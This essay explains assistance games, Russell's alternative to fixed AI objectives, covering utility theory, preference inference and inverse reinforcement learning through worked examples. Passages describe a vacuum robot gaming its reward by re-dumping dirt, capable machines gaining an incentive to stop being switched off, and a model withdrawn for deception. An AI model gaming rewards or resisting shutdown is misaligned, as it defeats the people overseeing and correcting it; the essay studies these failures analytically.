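# Inferring human preferences under uncertainty: assistance games as an alternative to fixed AI objectives

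## From fixed objectives to uncertainty about what people want

Assistance games are a mathematical framework for AI systems that help a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues introduced the framework in 2016. Russell has since promoted it as an alternative to the usual way of building AI systems, in which an engineer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it. In an assistance game, the machine instead aims to satisfy the person's preferences and learns about them from what the person does. Supporters expect such a machine to ask before it acts and to accept correction. Whether it would do so depends on conditions, some of which are hard to meet, and on how well preferences can be inferred from behaviour.

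### The standard model

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the standard model. People supply an objective, such as winning a chess game or getting someone to the airport, and the machine works out which actions will achieve it. Neighbouring fields divide the work in the same way. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists study agents who maximise utility. The
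 standard model comes from an old account of human intelligence, in which people act intelligently when they choose actions likely to achieve their ends. That account doesn't explain where the ends come from. This hardly matters for people, who pursue their own ends, but a machine has only the ends that someone gives it.

The standard model worked well for decades, mostly in settings where little could go wrong. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview Russell gave that October, includes his example of a robot that can only drive around a laboratory. It receives commands such as "go to the lift" or "bring the visitor here", and a person can foresee most of the possible consequences. Problems arise when a machine operates outside the laboratory and can do much more.

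The stock illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, so his food, drink and family turned to gold as well. His wish was clear, but it left out nearly everything else he cared about. Writers still use the comparison. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies it to a badly thought-out prompt, and Jucan (2026), in *O problemă tehnologică teoretizată cu decenii în urmă a devenit realitate*, presents it as a decades-old theoretical problem that has become real. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on current systems: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." These articles restate the worry but add no new evidence for it.

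The reasoning goes back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He had seen that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he thought the public was wrong to assume that a machine must stay under its maker's control. Speed worried him most. A bottle factory run for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

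People usually quote Wiener for his warning to make certain that the purpose we give a machine is the one "which we really desire". He gave this warning for cases where people cannot step in once the machine has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably. Wiener's disasters therefore require both that the purpose is wrong and that nobody can stop the machine in time.

A smaller example shows how the first failure can happen with little carelessness. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) take it from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor, and cleaning it up again, without end. If the room holds five units of dirt and each unit earns a point, the robot earns five points for cleaning the room once,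 but it can earn a hundred by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up twenty times.

The same mistaken reward does no harm in a robot that cannot open its own dust bin, because the best such a robot can do is clean the floor. If the robot can empty the bin, a worse behaviour scores higher. More capable machines have more options and search through them better, and some of the additional options score well but are ones nobody would have accepted. Capability also makes Wiener's second failure more likely. A machine usually achieves less of its objective if somebody switches it off, so a machine that can foresee this has an incentive to prevent it. A January 2020 profile of Russell in Quanta Magazine reports his view that robots with fixed goals will become riskier for this reason as they become more intelligent.

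Designers can sometimes solve the problem by writing a better objective. Rewarding a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning closes the vacuum robot's loophole, but the designer has to notice the loophole first, and there are many such problems to notice. Dorsa Sadigh, a robotics researcher at Stanford, told Quanta that people who are asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance". A car designed only to avoid collisions goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh had often sat behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Quanta's larger example is YouTube, whose recommendation algorithm, built to maximise viewing time, supposedly led viewers towards increasingly extreme videos. The evidence for this is weaker, at least in Quanta's account, since the detail comes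 from what one researcher noticed the site offering her.

### Three principles

According to Quanta, Russell began to form his alternative in 2014, when he came to think that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. This left the question of how a machine would know what that was. Some months later, while talking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he connected the question with inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had worked on since 1998. It uses observed behaviour to infer the objective that would explain it. A machine that did not know what people prefer could use something like this method to find out. Russell set out the resulting approach as three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

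1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It has no aims of its own, and self-preservation matters only so far as it helps the person.
2. At the outset the machine does not know what those preferences are. A machine that was certain would have nothing to learn from a person's objection, whereas a machine in doubt can treat the objection as information.
3. What the machine learns about preferences comes, in the end, from human behaviour. Behaviour includes speech and writing as well as choices, so an order such as "fetch me a coffee" becomes evidence about what the person wants, and stops being a goal to pursue at any cost.

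Russell chooses the word "preferences" deliberately. In a passage from his book that Gardels reproduces in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell complains that the word "values" makes people think of a moral code that somebody will install in the machine. He considers installing values a mistake because it is so hard to get them exactly right. He uses "preferences" in a more ordinary sense, to mean how desirable a person finds anything, "from pizza to paradise".

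Under the first principle, the machine's goal is to satisfy people's preferences, and it learns about them only when learning helps it do so, which is not always the case. Quanta's summary, that a machine's only goal should be to learn more about our preferences, is therefore not quite right.

### Utility, reward and belief

Suppose a home robot is cooking dinner for Anna, who wants either fish or curry tonight, and the robot does not know which.

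*Utility* is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is to someone. Suppose the dish Anna wants is worth 10 to her, the other dish −5, and bread and cheese 3 whichever dish she wants. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each case. If the robot puts the chance that Anna wants fish at 60 per cent, cooking fish has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

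| The robot serves | Anna wants fish (60%) | Anna wants curry (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Curry | −5 | 10 | 1 |
| Bread and cheese | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Choosing dinner is a single decision. For a machine that acts over many steps, researchers use a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state of the world and each action a number, such as one point for each unit of dirt the vacuum robot collects. The machine tries to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point two steps away counts as 0.81.

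A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes the whole problem by specifying the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, the discount factor and a starting point. For a vacuum robot in a two-room flat, a state records which room the robot is in and which rooms are dirty, and running the brush in a dirty room might clean it nine times out of ten. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. The solution to an MDP is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state.

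If the robot can see only the room it is standing in, part of the state is hidden and the problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot then has to act on a belief about the hidden part, such as a 70 per cent chance that the other room is dirty. In an assistance game, the hidden part is the set of numbers that determine the person's reward function, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as θ.

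The robot's 60 per cent for fish is its *prior* belief, held before it sees any evidence. Suppose Anna then takes a lemon out of the fridge, which she does on 80 per cent of the evenings when she wants fish and 30 per cent of those when she wants curry. The probability that she wants fish and takes out a lemon is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that she wants curry and takes one out is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. After seeing the lemon, the robot's *posterior* belief that she wants fish is therefore 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12), or 80 per cent. If she leaves the lemon in the fridge, the same calculation lowers the probability of fish to 30 per cent.

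### When uncertainty makes a difference

The proposal depends on what the robot can do with such evidence. Suppose the robot has to make dinner while Anna is out, and no evidence will ever come. It serves fish, because 4 is the highest number in the last column. A second robot, built on the standard model and certain that fish is worth 4, curry 1, and bread and cheese 3, would also serve fish. The first robot can only average over its uncertainty, and it acts on those averages exactly as it would on a fixed objective.

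This holds for problems of any length. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove it, adapting a result that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. Write R(s) for the unknown reward in state s, γ for the discount factor and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the machine passes through. The machine wants to maximise

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ],

where E is an average over two things at once: the possible reward functions, and the ways the world might go. If the machine gets no evidence about R, its policy cannot depend on which reward function is the true one, and neither can the states it is likely to visit. So one may take the average over reward functions first, separately for each state. This gives a single function R̄(s), the mean reward in state s, and the quantity to maximise becomes

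E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + γ²R̄(s₂) + … ].

That is an ordinary MDP with a known reward, and it has the same optimal policies as the original problem. The proof requires total rewards to be bounded, which is a mild condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same fact to conclude that a robot working alone after training should maximise its mean estimate of the reward.

The argument fails if the robot can watch Anna for a minute before it cooks, because its policy can then depend on the true reward through what she does with the lemon. With probability 0.6 she takes the lemon out, the robot serves fish, and the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. With probability 0.4 she leaves it in, the robot serves curry, and the expected utility is 5.5. The average is 6.4, compared with 4 for cooking straight away. If waiting lowers Anna's utility by one unit, the average is still 5.4. The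 robot with the fixed numbers 4, 1 and 3 would never wait, since nothing Anna did could change its ranking of the dishes and waiting would only lose the one unit.

The evidence also has to be good enough to change the decision. If the lemon were a poor clue that moved the belief only to 65 or 55 per cent, fish would be the best choice either way and watching would gain nothing. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a case in between, where the machine has to start work before it knows the reward and has a fixed chance of learning it at each step. Until it learns the reward, the machine does best by balancing the average reward against keeping its ability to do well under many different rewards. The chance of learning determines the balance, and if that chance is zero, only the average reward matters.

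Russell's second principle has little effect without the third. A machine that is uncertain about what people want, but expects to learn nothing more, can pursue its best guess as single-mindedly as a machine with a fixed objective. It defers to people, and in particular lets them switch it off, only while it expects to learn something from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even the uncertain machine has a fixed objective in a sense, which is to maximise the person's reward, but they leave open what that reward is.

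### Russell in October 2026

OpenAI had just scrapped a model that it meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell commented, "I think it's about time," in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview, according to InternetUA, he said that he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He said people conclude from the term that the only solution is to build machines perfectly aligned with us, which know exactly what we want and help us get it. He considers that goal unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something done once, before leaving the system to run on its own.

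The 2016 paper on assistance games, which Russell co-wrote, describes its subject as the value alignment problem, so his regret extends to his own earlier vocabulary, though not to assistance games themselves. A machine that knew exactly what people want would need no further evidence from them and could safely run on the standard model. Assistance games are meant for the case in which nobody can build such a machine. In the same interview, Russell criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He called instead for compulsory state certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft, which must undergo long testing and be certified safe before they may fly.

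## Preferences over whole future lives

Preferences in an assistance game cover a person's whole future life, not just everyday choices like Anna's between fish and curry. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) defines them with a thought experiment. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead from now on, in such detail that watching it would be like living it. You could then say which life you prefer, or that you don't mind which you get. Your preferences are the answers you would give for every possible pair of films.

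Russell acknowledges that nobody can carry out this test. He offers it as a definition of what the machine has to find out. He expects that for many pairs of lives a clear answer would emerge long before every detail was filled in, though you might not be able to predict your answer from a plot summary.

### Explicit and implicit preferences

Some of Anna's preferences are explicit. She has thought about whether she wants to go on living in the city, and she could tell the robot. Most are implicit, meaning that she would rank the alternatives if she saw them in enough detail but has never done so. Russell gave the colour of the sky as an example when he spoke to the podcaster Sean Carroll in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Development economists and moral philosophers have written books about what people need, but none of them mentions what colour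 people want the sky to be. Nobody has tested how upset people would be if it changed, yet a machine that could change it would need information about that preference.

People could not have worked out their whole ranking in advance, because there are too many possible lives. Russell estimates that a person sends about twenty trillion commands to their muscles in a lifetime. To show how many different lives that allows, he imagines a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in the world, listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year, it would have reached sequences of eleven words.

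*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a post by a newcomer to the field, objects that nobody could take in all the lives open to them, and that even an enormous computer would have to simplify the possibilities somewhere. The point about people is weaker than it looks, since they would only have to compare two films at a time. But the point about computers is a good one, because a machine has to describe lives in some vocabulary and cannot learn a preference about anything that vocabulary leaves out.

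If preferences can be implicit, there must be some limit on which ones people can attribute to Anna, and Russell sets it by requiring a link to choice. He thinks it would probably be meaningless to say that a preference exists if it had no effect on any choice the person might make, actual or hypothetical. Anna's preference about the sky meets this requirement because it would lead her to choose one film over another, even if nobody ever offers her the choice.

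The films also show what happens to other people, as far into the future as the viewer cares about. Someone who would choose a life of self-denial to relieve the suffering of others prefers that life, in Russell's sense, and is rational to do so. The definition does not refer to pleasure, money, or a single ideal ranking for everybody. Russell wants machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences.

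### Orders, goals and moods

What people say they want is often a poor guide to which film of their future life they would choose. King Midas wished for the golden touch, but he would hardly have chosen the film in which his family turned to gold.

Orders are narrower than preferences too. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, to fetch coffee, but the station has none. A robot that treated the order as its goal would go to the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and return ten days later with dried-up coffee. The order is better treated as evidence that Harriet would like coffee and believes there is some nearby at a price she would pay. If the only coffee costs twenty-two dollars, her belief was wrong, and Robbie should come back and tell her. She may only have wanted something to wake her up, in which case tea or a cola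 would do.

A stated goal usually has unstated limits. Russell pointed out to Carroll that a passenger who says "take me to the airport" does not mean no matter what. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, she doesn't want the driver to take a two-hundred-mile detour and deliver her an hour after her flight has left. The driver knows when to give up because he has some idea of her other preferences.

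Moods can lead people to act against their preferences. If Harriet slaps her ten-year-old daughter in anger and frustration, she may regret it at once. Robbie should usually attribute the slap to a loss of self-control and not infer that she likes hurting the child. But he can still learn from her anger. If she is angry because the girl won't do her homework, he can learn how much she wants her daughter to have a better start in life than she had.

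### From a ranking to a utility function

People can rarely be certain which life a decision will lead to. Moving abroad might give Anna a 70 per cent chance of one life and a 30 per cent chance of another, so her ranking has to cover lotteries over lives as well as the lives themselves. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number for each outcome can represent such a ranking. The usual modern statement of their result has four conditions, where A, B and C can be lives or lotteries.

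- *Completeness*: for any A and B, Anna prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
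- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a p chance of A to the same chance of B when both lotteries otherwise give C. This holds for every C and every p above zero.

A ranking satisfies all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

Anna prefers L to M if and only if E[u(L)] > E[u(M)],

where E[u(L)] is the expected utility of L. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the ranking as it was. So the theorem gives no way to compare the size of Anna's utilities with anyone else's, which matters once a machine serves several people.

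The continuity condition also gives a way to measure utility. Russell asked the graduate students in his class what chance of winning a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed ten million. They answered about 50 per cent. If winning nothing has utility 0 and a billion has utility 100, ten million has a utility of about 50 for these students, even though it is a hundredth of the money. In principle, one could measure the utility of lives in the same way, by asking Anna what chance of the best life, with the worst life as the alternative, would make her give up a guaranteed life in between.

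She does not have to do these calculations herself. Blinking when a finger approaches your eye is rational even though you calculate nothing. The theorem only requires that some utility function could represent her preferences.

Experiments can partly test whether people's preferences fit together. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options, so the independence condition rules out this pattern. Russell told Carroll that people do seem able to rank outcomes consistently, but that they don't quite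 follow some of the other axioms.

### Adding up the moments

Most of the mathematics in this field uses a reward function, which scores moments, instead of a utility function over whole lives. Moving from one to the other requires a further assumption, which Russell calls stationarity. If two futures begin with the same event and Anna prefers the first future, stationarity requires that she still prefer it after the event has happened. Russell notes that a rational person need not accept this assumption. Under it, the utility of a life is the sum of the rewards for the events in it, possibly with a discount for later ones. Russell traces the idea of such a sum to the "hedonic calculus" of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.

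The assumption excludes some common preferences. Here are two lives made up of the same five moments in opposite order.

| Life | Rewards, in order | Undiscounted total | Total with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 30 | 22.9 |
| Declining | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 30 | 26.3 |

Many people would rather have a life that gets better than one that gets worse. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argued that the improving life can be better even when the moments in each add up to the same amount. An undiscounted sum treats the two lives as equal, and the usual discounting favours the one that declines. Preferences about wages provide some evidence. Also in 1991, George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman reported that most of the adults they surveyed preferred wages that rose over the years to wages that fell, for the same total, although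 anyone paid more at the start could have invested the difference. A rising wage may appeal partly as a sign of success, so the result only suggests what people would say about whole lives.

Russell compares a sequence of five moments worth 10 each with one whose moments are worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0. The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but he sees no reason why Harriet should not prefer the second. She might care most about the best moment she ever has. The slides of a 2019 talk by Russell (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list "inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences" among the ways real people are more complicated than the model.

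A designer can avoid this problem by putting more into the description of each state. If the state records everything that has happened so far, a single reward at the end can equal the utility of the whole life. But the number of states then grows exponentially. With ten possible levels at each step, there are 100,000 different histories after five steps and 10⁸⁰ after eighty. Designers therefore keep the description short, which leaves out any preference that depends on the order of events, or on the memory of them, unless someone thought to include it. The original assistance game of 2016 has the same weakness, because its hidden numbers θ determine a reward function.

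### A fruit nobody has tasted

People often don't know what they would prefer. Some people rank durian, a strong-smelling fruit, above every other fruit, while others compare it to sewage and stale vomit. Russell avoided trying it before he published his book so that he could honestly say he didn't know which group he belonged to. He couldn't have found out by thinking about it, but he maintains that there was already an answer, which depended on what he was like, and that he could have discovered it by eating some. A sufficiently detailed film would include the taste, so under this definition a person can have a preference about durian without knowing what it is.

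This means a machine could know a person's preferences better than the person does. If Robbie could detect that Harriet has a strong genetic disposition to hate the taste of durian, it would have little doubt about a preference that Harriet is still unsure of. Harriet can also be wrong about her own preferences. She might avoid durian for years, then love it when somebody slips a piece into her fruit salad.

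Uncertainty can also come from the difficulty of the problem. A Go player may be unable to say which of two positions she prefers because the consequences branch too far for her to follow, even though she lacks no experience that would help. Larger decisions usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a careers adviser offers a school leaver a choice between librarian and coal miner. She doesn't know how much she would mind coal dust, can't work out what she would make of either career, and has no idea how long the local mine will stay open. Russell concludes that answers to thinly described choices like this are only indirect evidence of her preferences, not the preferences themselves.

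The durian is an easy case because tasting a fruit changes the taster very little. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child, where the experience may change what the person cares about. A film detailed enough to convey parenthood might change the viewer before she could say whether she preferred that life. Russell appeals to "who you are now", but it is unclear whether she is still that person after watching the film.

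### Two selves and a bucket of cold water

Another hard case comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose subjects held a hand in painfully cold water twice, seven minutes apart. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds at 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The order varied between subjects. When they then chose which trial to repeat, the great majority chose the longer one.

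This choice makes no sense if the trials are judged moment by moment, since the long trial contains all the discomfort of the short one and then adds more. Kahneman attributes the choice to a remembering self, which judges an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignores how long it lasted. The worst moments of the two trials were equally bad, but the long one ended a degree warmer. The experiencing self, which lives through each second, would have been better off with the short trial.

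Kahneman wrote that the remembering self "simply made a mistake", but also that a theory of well-being cannot ignore what people want. Russell leans towards the remembering self. If someone has tried both Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because a secret pleasure meter recorded a higher total for Coke. The memory of a wedding day can also sustain someone through years of drudgery, and the memory of the worst thing that ever happened to her can come back for the rest of her life, so it may be perfectly sensible to give the extremes extra weight.

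That defence works better for weddings than for cold water, since few people will still be thinking about the cold water a year later. The experiment also raises a problem for the film test. Kahneman's subjects did a small version of what Russell imagines. They lived through both alternatives in full and then said which they preferred. Anyone who watches two films of her future would also have to judge them from memory, and might favour a longer and worse life because its last scenes were mild. She might change her mind if told that this life contained more suffering at no gain. The definition leaves open which of her two answers counts.

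### When there may be no ranking to find

Suppose that Anna could become a concert pianist abroad or a doctor in the village where she grew up, and after years of thought she favours neither. To test whether she is indifferent, we can offer her the pianist's life with a slightly nicer flat. If she were indifferent, she would now choose the pianist's life, since even a small advantage breaks a tie. If she prefers the nicer flat to the ordinary one but still can't rank either pianist's life against the doctor's, she isn't indifferent. The philosopher Joseph Raz used cases like this to argue that some options are incomparable. If the two lives are incomparable for Anna, her ranking has a gap and fails the completeness condition.

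Other evidence suggests that people make up part of the ranking on the spot. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. These bets had exact odds and prizes, so Russell can't blame a vague description, as he can for the school leaver's hesitation. If people had been reporting an existing ranking, both questions should have produced the same order. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's remark that experiments support consistent rankings. Supporters of the film test can reply that it asks only for direct choices and never for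 prices, but they then need to explain why one way of asking is more trustworthy than another.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies the objection directly to assistance games. The machine in such a game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one, because the designers assumed that she does. In a 2021 BBC Reith Lecture, quoted in HIFA's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Russell called for AI systems that "know they don't know the true objective", wording that assumes a true objective exists.

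Anna's two careers show why the difference matters. Suppose the robot considers two utility functions, one giving most weight to achievement and the other to home, and thinks each has an even chance of being hers.

| Anna's life | Achievement counts most | Home counts most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist abroad | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Pianist with a nicer flat | 10.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Village doctor | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
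| A catastrophe | −100 | −100 | −100 |

If the robot had to choose between the ordinary pianist's life and the doctor's without learning any more, it would pick the piano, because 6 is more than 5.5. If it could find out which function was Anna's, it would choose the piano in one case and medicine in the other, for an average of 8.5. It would therefore give up as much as 2.5 units to get an answer from her. But if Anna has no complete ranking, no answer exists. She may say something just to end the conversation, and the robot will treat her reply as her real preference and stop asking.

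In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that if one drops completeness, keeps the other conditions and slightly strengthens continuity, a set of utility functions represents the ranking, rather than a single one. Anna finds A at least as good as B when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. On this reading, the second and third columns of the table both describe Anna's preferences, and the last column has no meaning. She ranks the nicer flat above the ordinary one and every career above the catastrophe, but does not rank the pianist against the doctor.

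A designer could therefore let the robot consider sets of utility functions as well as single ones. Spizzirri replies to such proposals that the machine still has to act, so it must weigh the functions against one another, pick arbitrarily, or hand every such decision to a person, which doesn't scale. This describes the options fairly, but handing over the decision looks less burdensome for a choice of career than for the thousands of small choices a robot makes in a day. For those, an arbitrary pick may do little harm.

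Spizzirri's main premise is less secure. It comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. Spizzirri writes in one place that Berlin's critique shows the assumption of a utility function to be false, and in another only that, if Berlin is correct, no utility function can completely represent human values. Only the second claim is defensible, and even that rests on a claim about values, whereas Russell's assumption is about people's preferences. Anna may have a settled view about whether she would rather live with liberty or equality even if there is no correct way to weigh them. The small-improvement test and the experiments with bets are better evidence against a complete ranking because they are about what people actually prefer.

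Russell has two replies to the charge of incoherence. The first is that a machine can satisfy whatever part of a person's preferences is consistent. He imagines someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the robot serves, she would rather have another, and no robot design can change that. But she prefers any of the three to no pizza, so the robot can at least give her one. The same holds for gaps in a person's preferences. Anna's robot cannot choose her career, but it can keep both careers open and make sure she gets the nicer flat if she chooses the piano.

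His other reply is that keeping very capable machines from destroying us requires assuming only that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when it is described in great detail. Gaps in the ranking hardly affect this claim, as the last row of the table shows, and neither do circular preferences about pizza. But this weaker assumption gives up much of what the approach promised. A machine with only the information that people dislike catastrophes would have little basis for helping anybody in particular, and it may not detect a catastrophe that arrives slowly, through changes that each look acceptable.

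*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* suggests first testing any method that claims to turn messy preferences into rational ones on a simple made-up agent whose preferences have some human-like features. People could then check whether the result matches their intuitions about what the agent wants. This would at least show how much of the resulting ranking came from the method rather than the agent's preferences.

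In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue that AI alignment should drop preferences as its target. They argue that a preference ranking leaves out what values mean to the people who hold them, that values may be incommensurable, and that rational people need not maximise expected utility. They add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards.

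Standards based on an assistant's role can deal with some things that preferences handle badly. A human assistant keeps a client's confidences because the job requires it, and needn't first estimate how much the client values secrecy. But an assistant can learn very little from its role about the particular person it works for. A good assistant still has to find out whether Anna wants fish or curry, and whether she would leave the city for a village practice, so the role itself requires learning her preferences. Role-based standards could limit what a machine does with its estimate of those preferences, and could specify when it should stop pressing her for a ranking she doesn't have.

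## How preferences are inferred from choices

Anna's robot cannot show her films of her future, so it has to infer her preferences from what she does. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. It also needs a human model, which gives the probability that Anna would take a given action if a particular candidate were her reward function. When she acts, the robot raises the probability of the candidates that made her action likely and lowers the probability of the others. The robot that saw Anna take out a lemon reasoned this way, but its human model was two made-up numbers, 80 per cent and 30 per cent. Most research on inferring preferences is about how to get such numbers.

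### Revealed preference

Economists were the first to study how to infer preferences from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone. He hoped to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes the test Samuelson built on this idea, which requires that she never reveal the opposite preference between the two baskets on another occasion.

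Suppose coffee costs £2 a bag and tea £1. Anna buys four bags of coffee and one of tea for £9, when one coffee and four teas would have cost £6. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one coffee and four teas for £9, although her first basket would now cost £6. The first purchase suggests that she prefers the basket with more coffee, and the second suggests the opposite. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it contains no such reversal, either directly or through a chain of other baskets. His theorem covers only utility functions under which some slightly different basket is always better. Without that restriction, any record would fit a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets.

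The test is too strict for a robot to use, since Anna would fail it if she picked up the wrong bag once. It also treats each purchase separately, although much of what people do has benefits that come only later.

### The reward that explains everything

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, asked the reverse question of which reward function would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell gave algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They meant them to help scientists find out what an animal is trying to achieve, and to help engineers teach a machine a skill by demonstrating it. Teaching by demonstration is attractive because rewards are hard to write even for small jobs. *A Primer on Maximum Causal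 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot putting a peg in a hole using only camera images.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. A reward function R then explains Anna's policy if no other policy would earn more:

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ] under Anna's policy ≥ the same sum under any other policy.

If R is zero in every state, both sides of the condition equal zero, so it holds whatever Anna does. A reward of zero everywhere therefore explains any behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, and so does any other constant reward.

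Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Nathan Ratliff and colleagues developed the full *maximum margin* version in 2006, according to course slides from McGill University (2024). The method needs a limit on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles the margin. Its criterion for choosing one reward function from the many that fit also has little to do with what the person wants.

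Assuming optimal behaviour causes a further problem. If Anna takes coffee on nine mornings and tea on the tenth, in identical circumstances, both choices can be optimal only if she is indifferent between them. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a *maximum entropy* method that allows for mistakes. It describes each route through the world by a few features, such as its length or the number of vases broken along the way. It then picks the most spread-out probability distribution over routes that matches the person's average on each feature, because this adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. A route's probability under this distribution rises exponentially with its reward.

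In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead of searching for a single one. An assistance game needs a method of this kind, because a robot that settled on one reward function would be pursuing a fixed objective, as in the standard model.

### A walk for coffee

The usual human model treats people as *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. The probability of choosing option c is

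P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief:

P(candidate | choice) is proportional to P(choice | candidate) × P(candidate).

Suppose Anna has tea in her kitchen but walks down the road for coffee. Under hypothesis A, coffee is worth 2 units more to her than tea, after subtracting the trouble of the walk. Under hypothesis B, it is worth 1 unit less. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two hypotheses and assumes that β is 1.

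| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| exp(value of coffee), with tea at 0 | 7.39 | 0.37 |
| exp(value of tea) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that she walks for coffee | 7.39 / 8.39 = 88% | 0.37 / 1.37 = 27% |

After one walk, the probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77 per cent. After a second it is 91 per cent, and after a third 97 per cent. If Anna had stayed in for tea on the first day, the probability of A would have fallen to 14 per cent.

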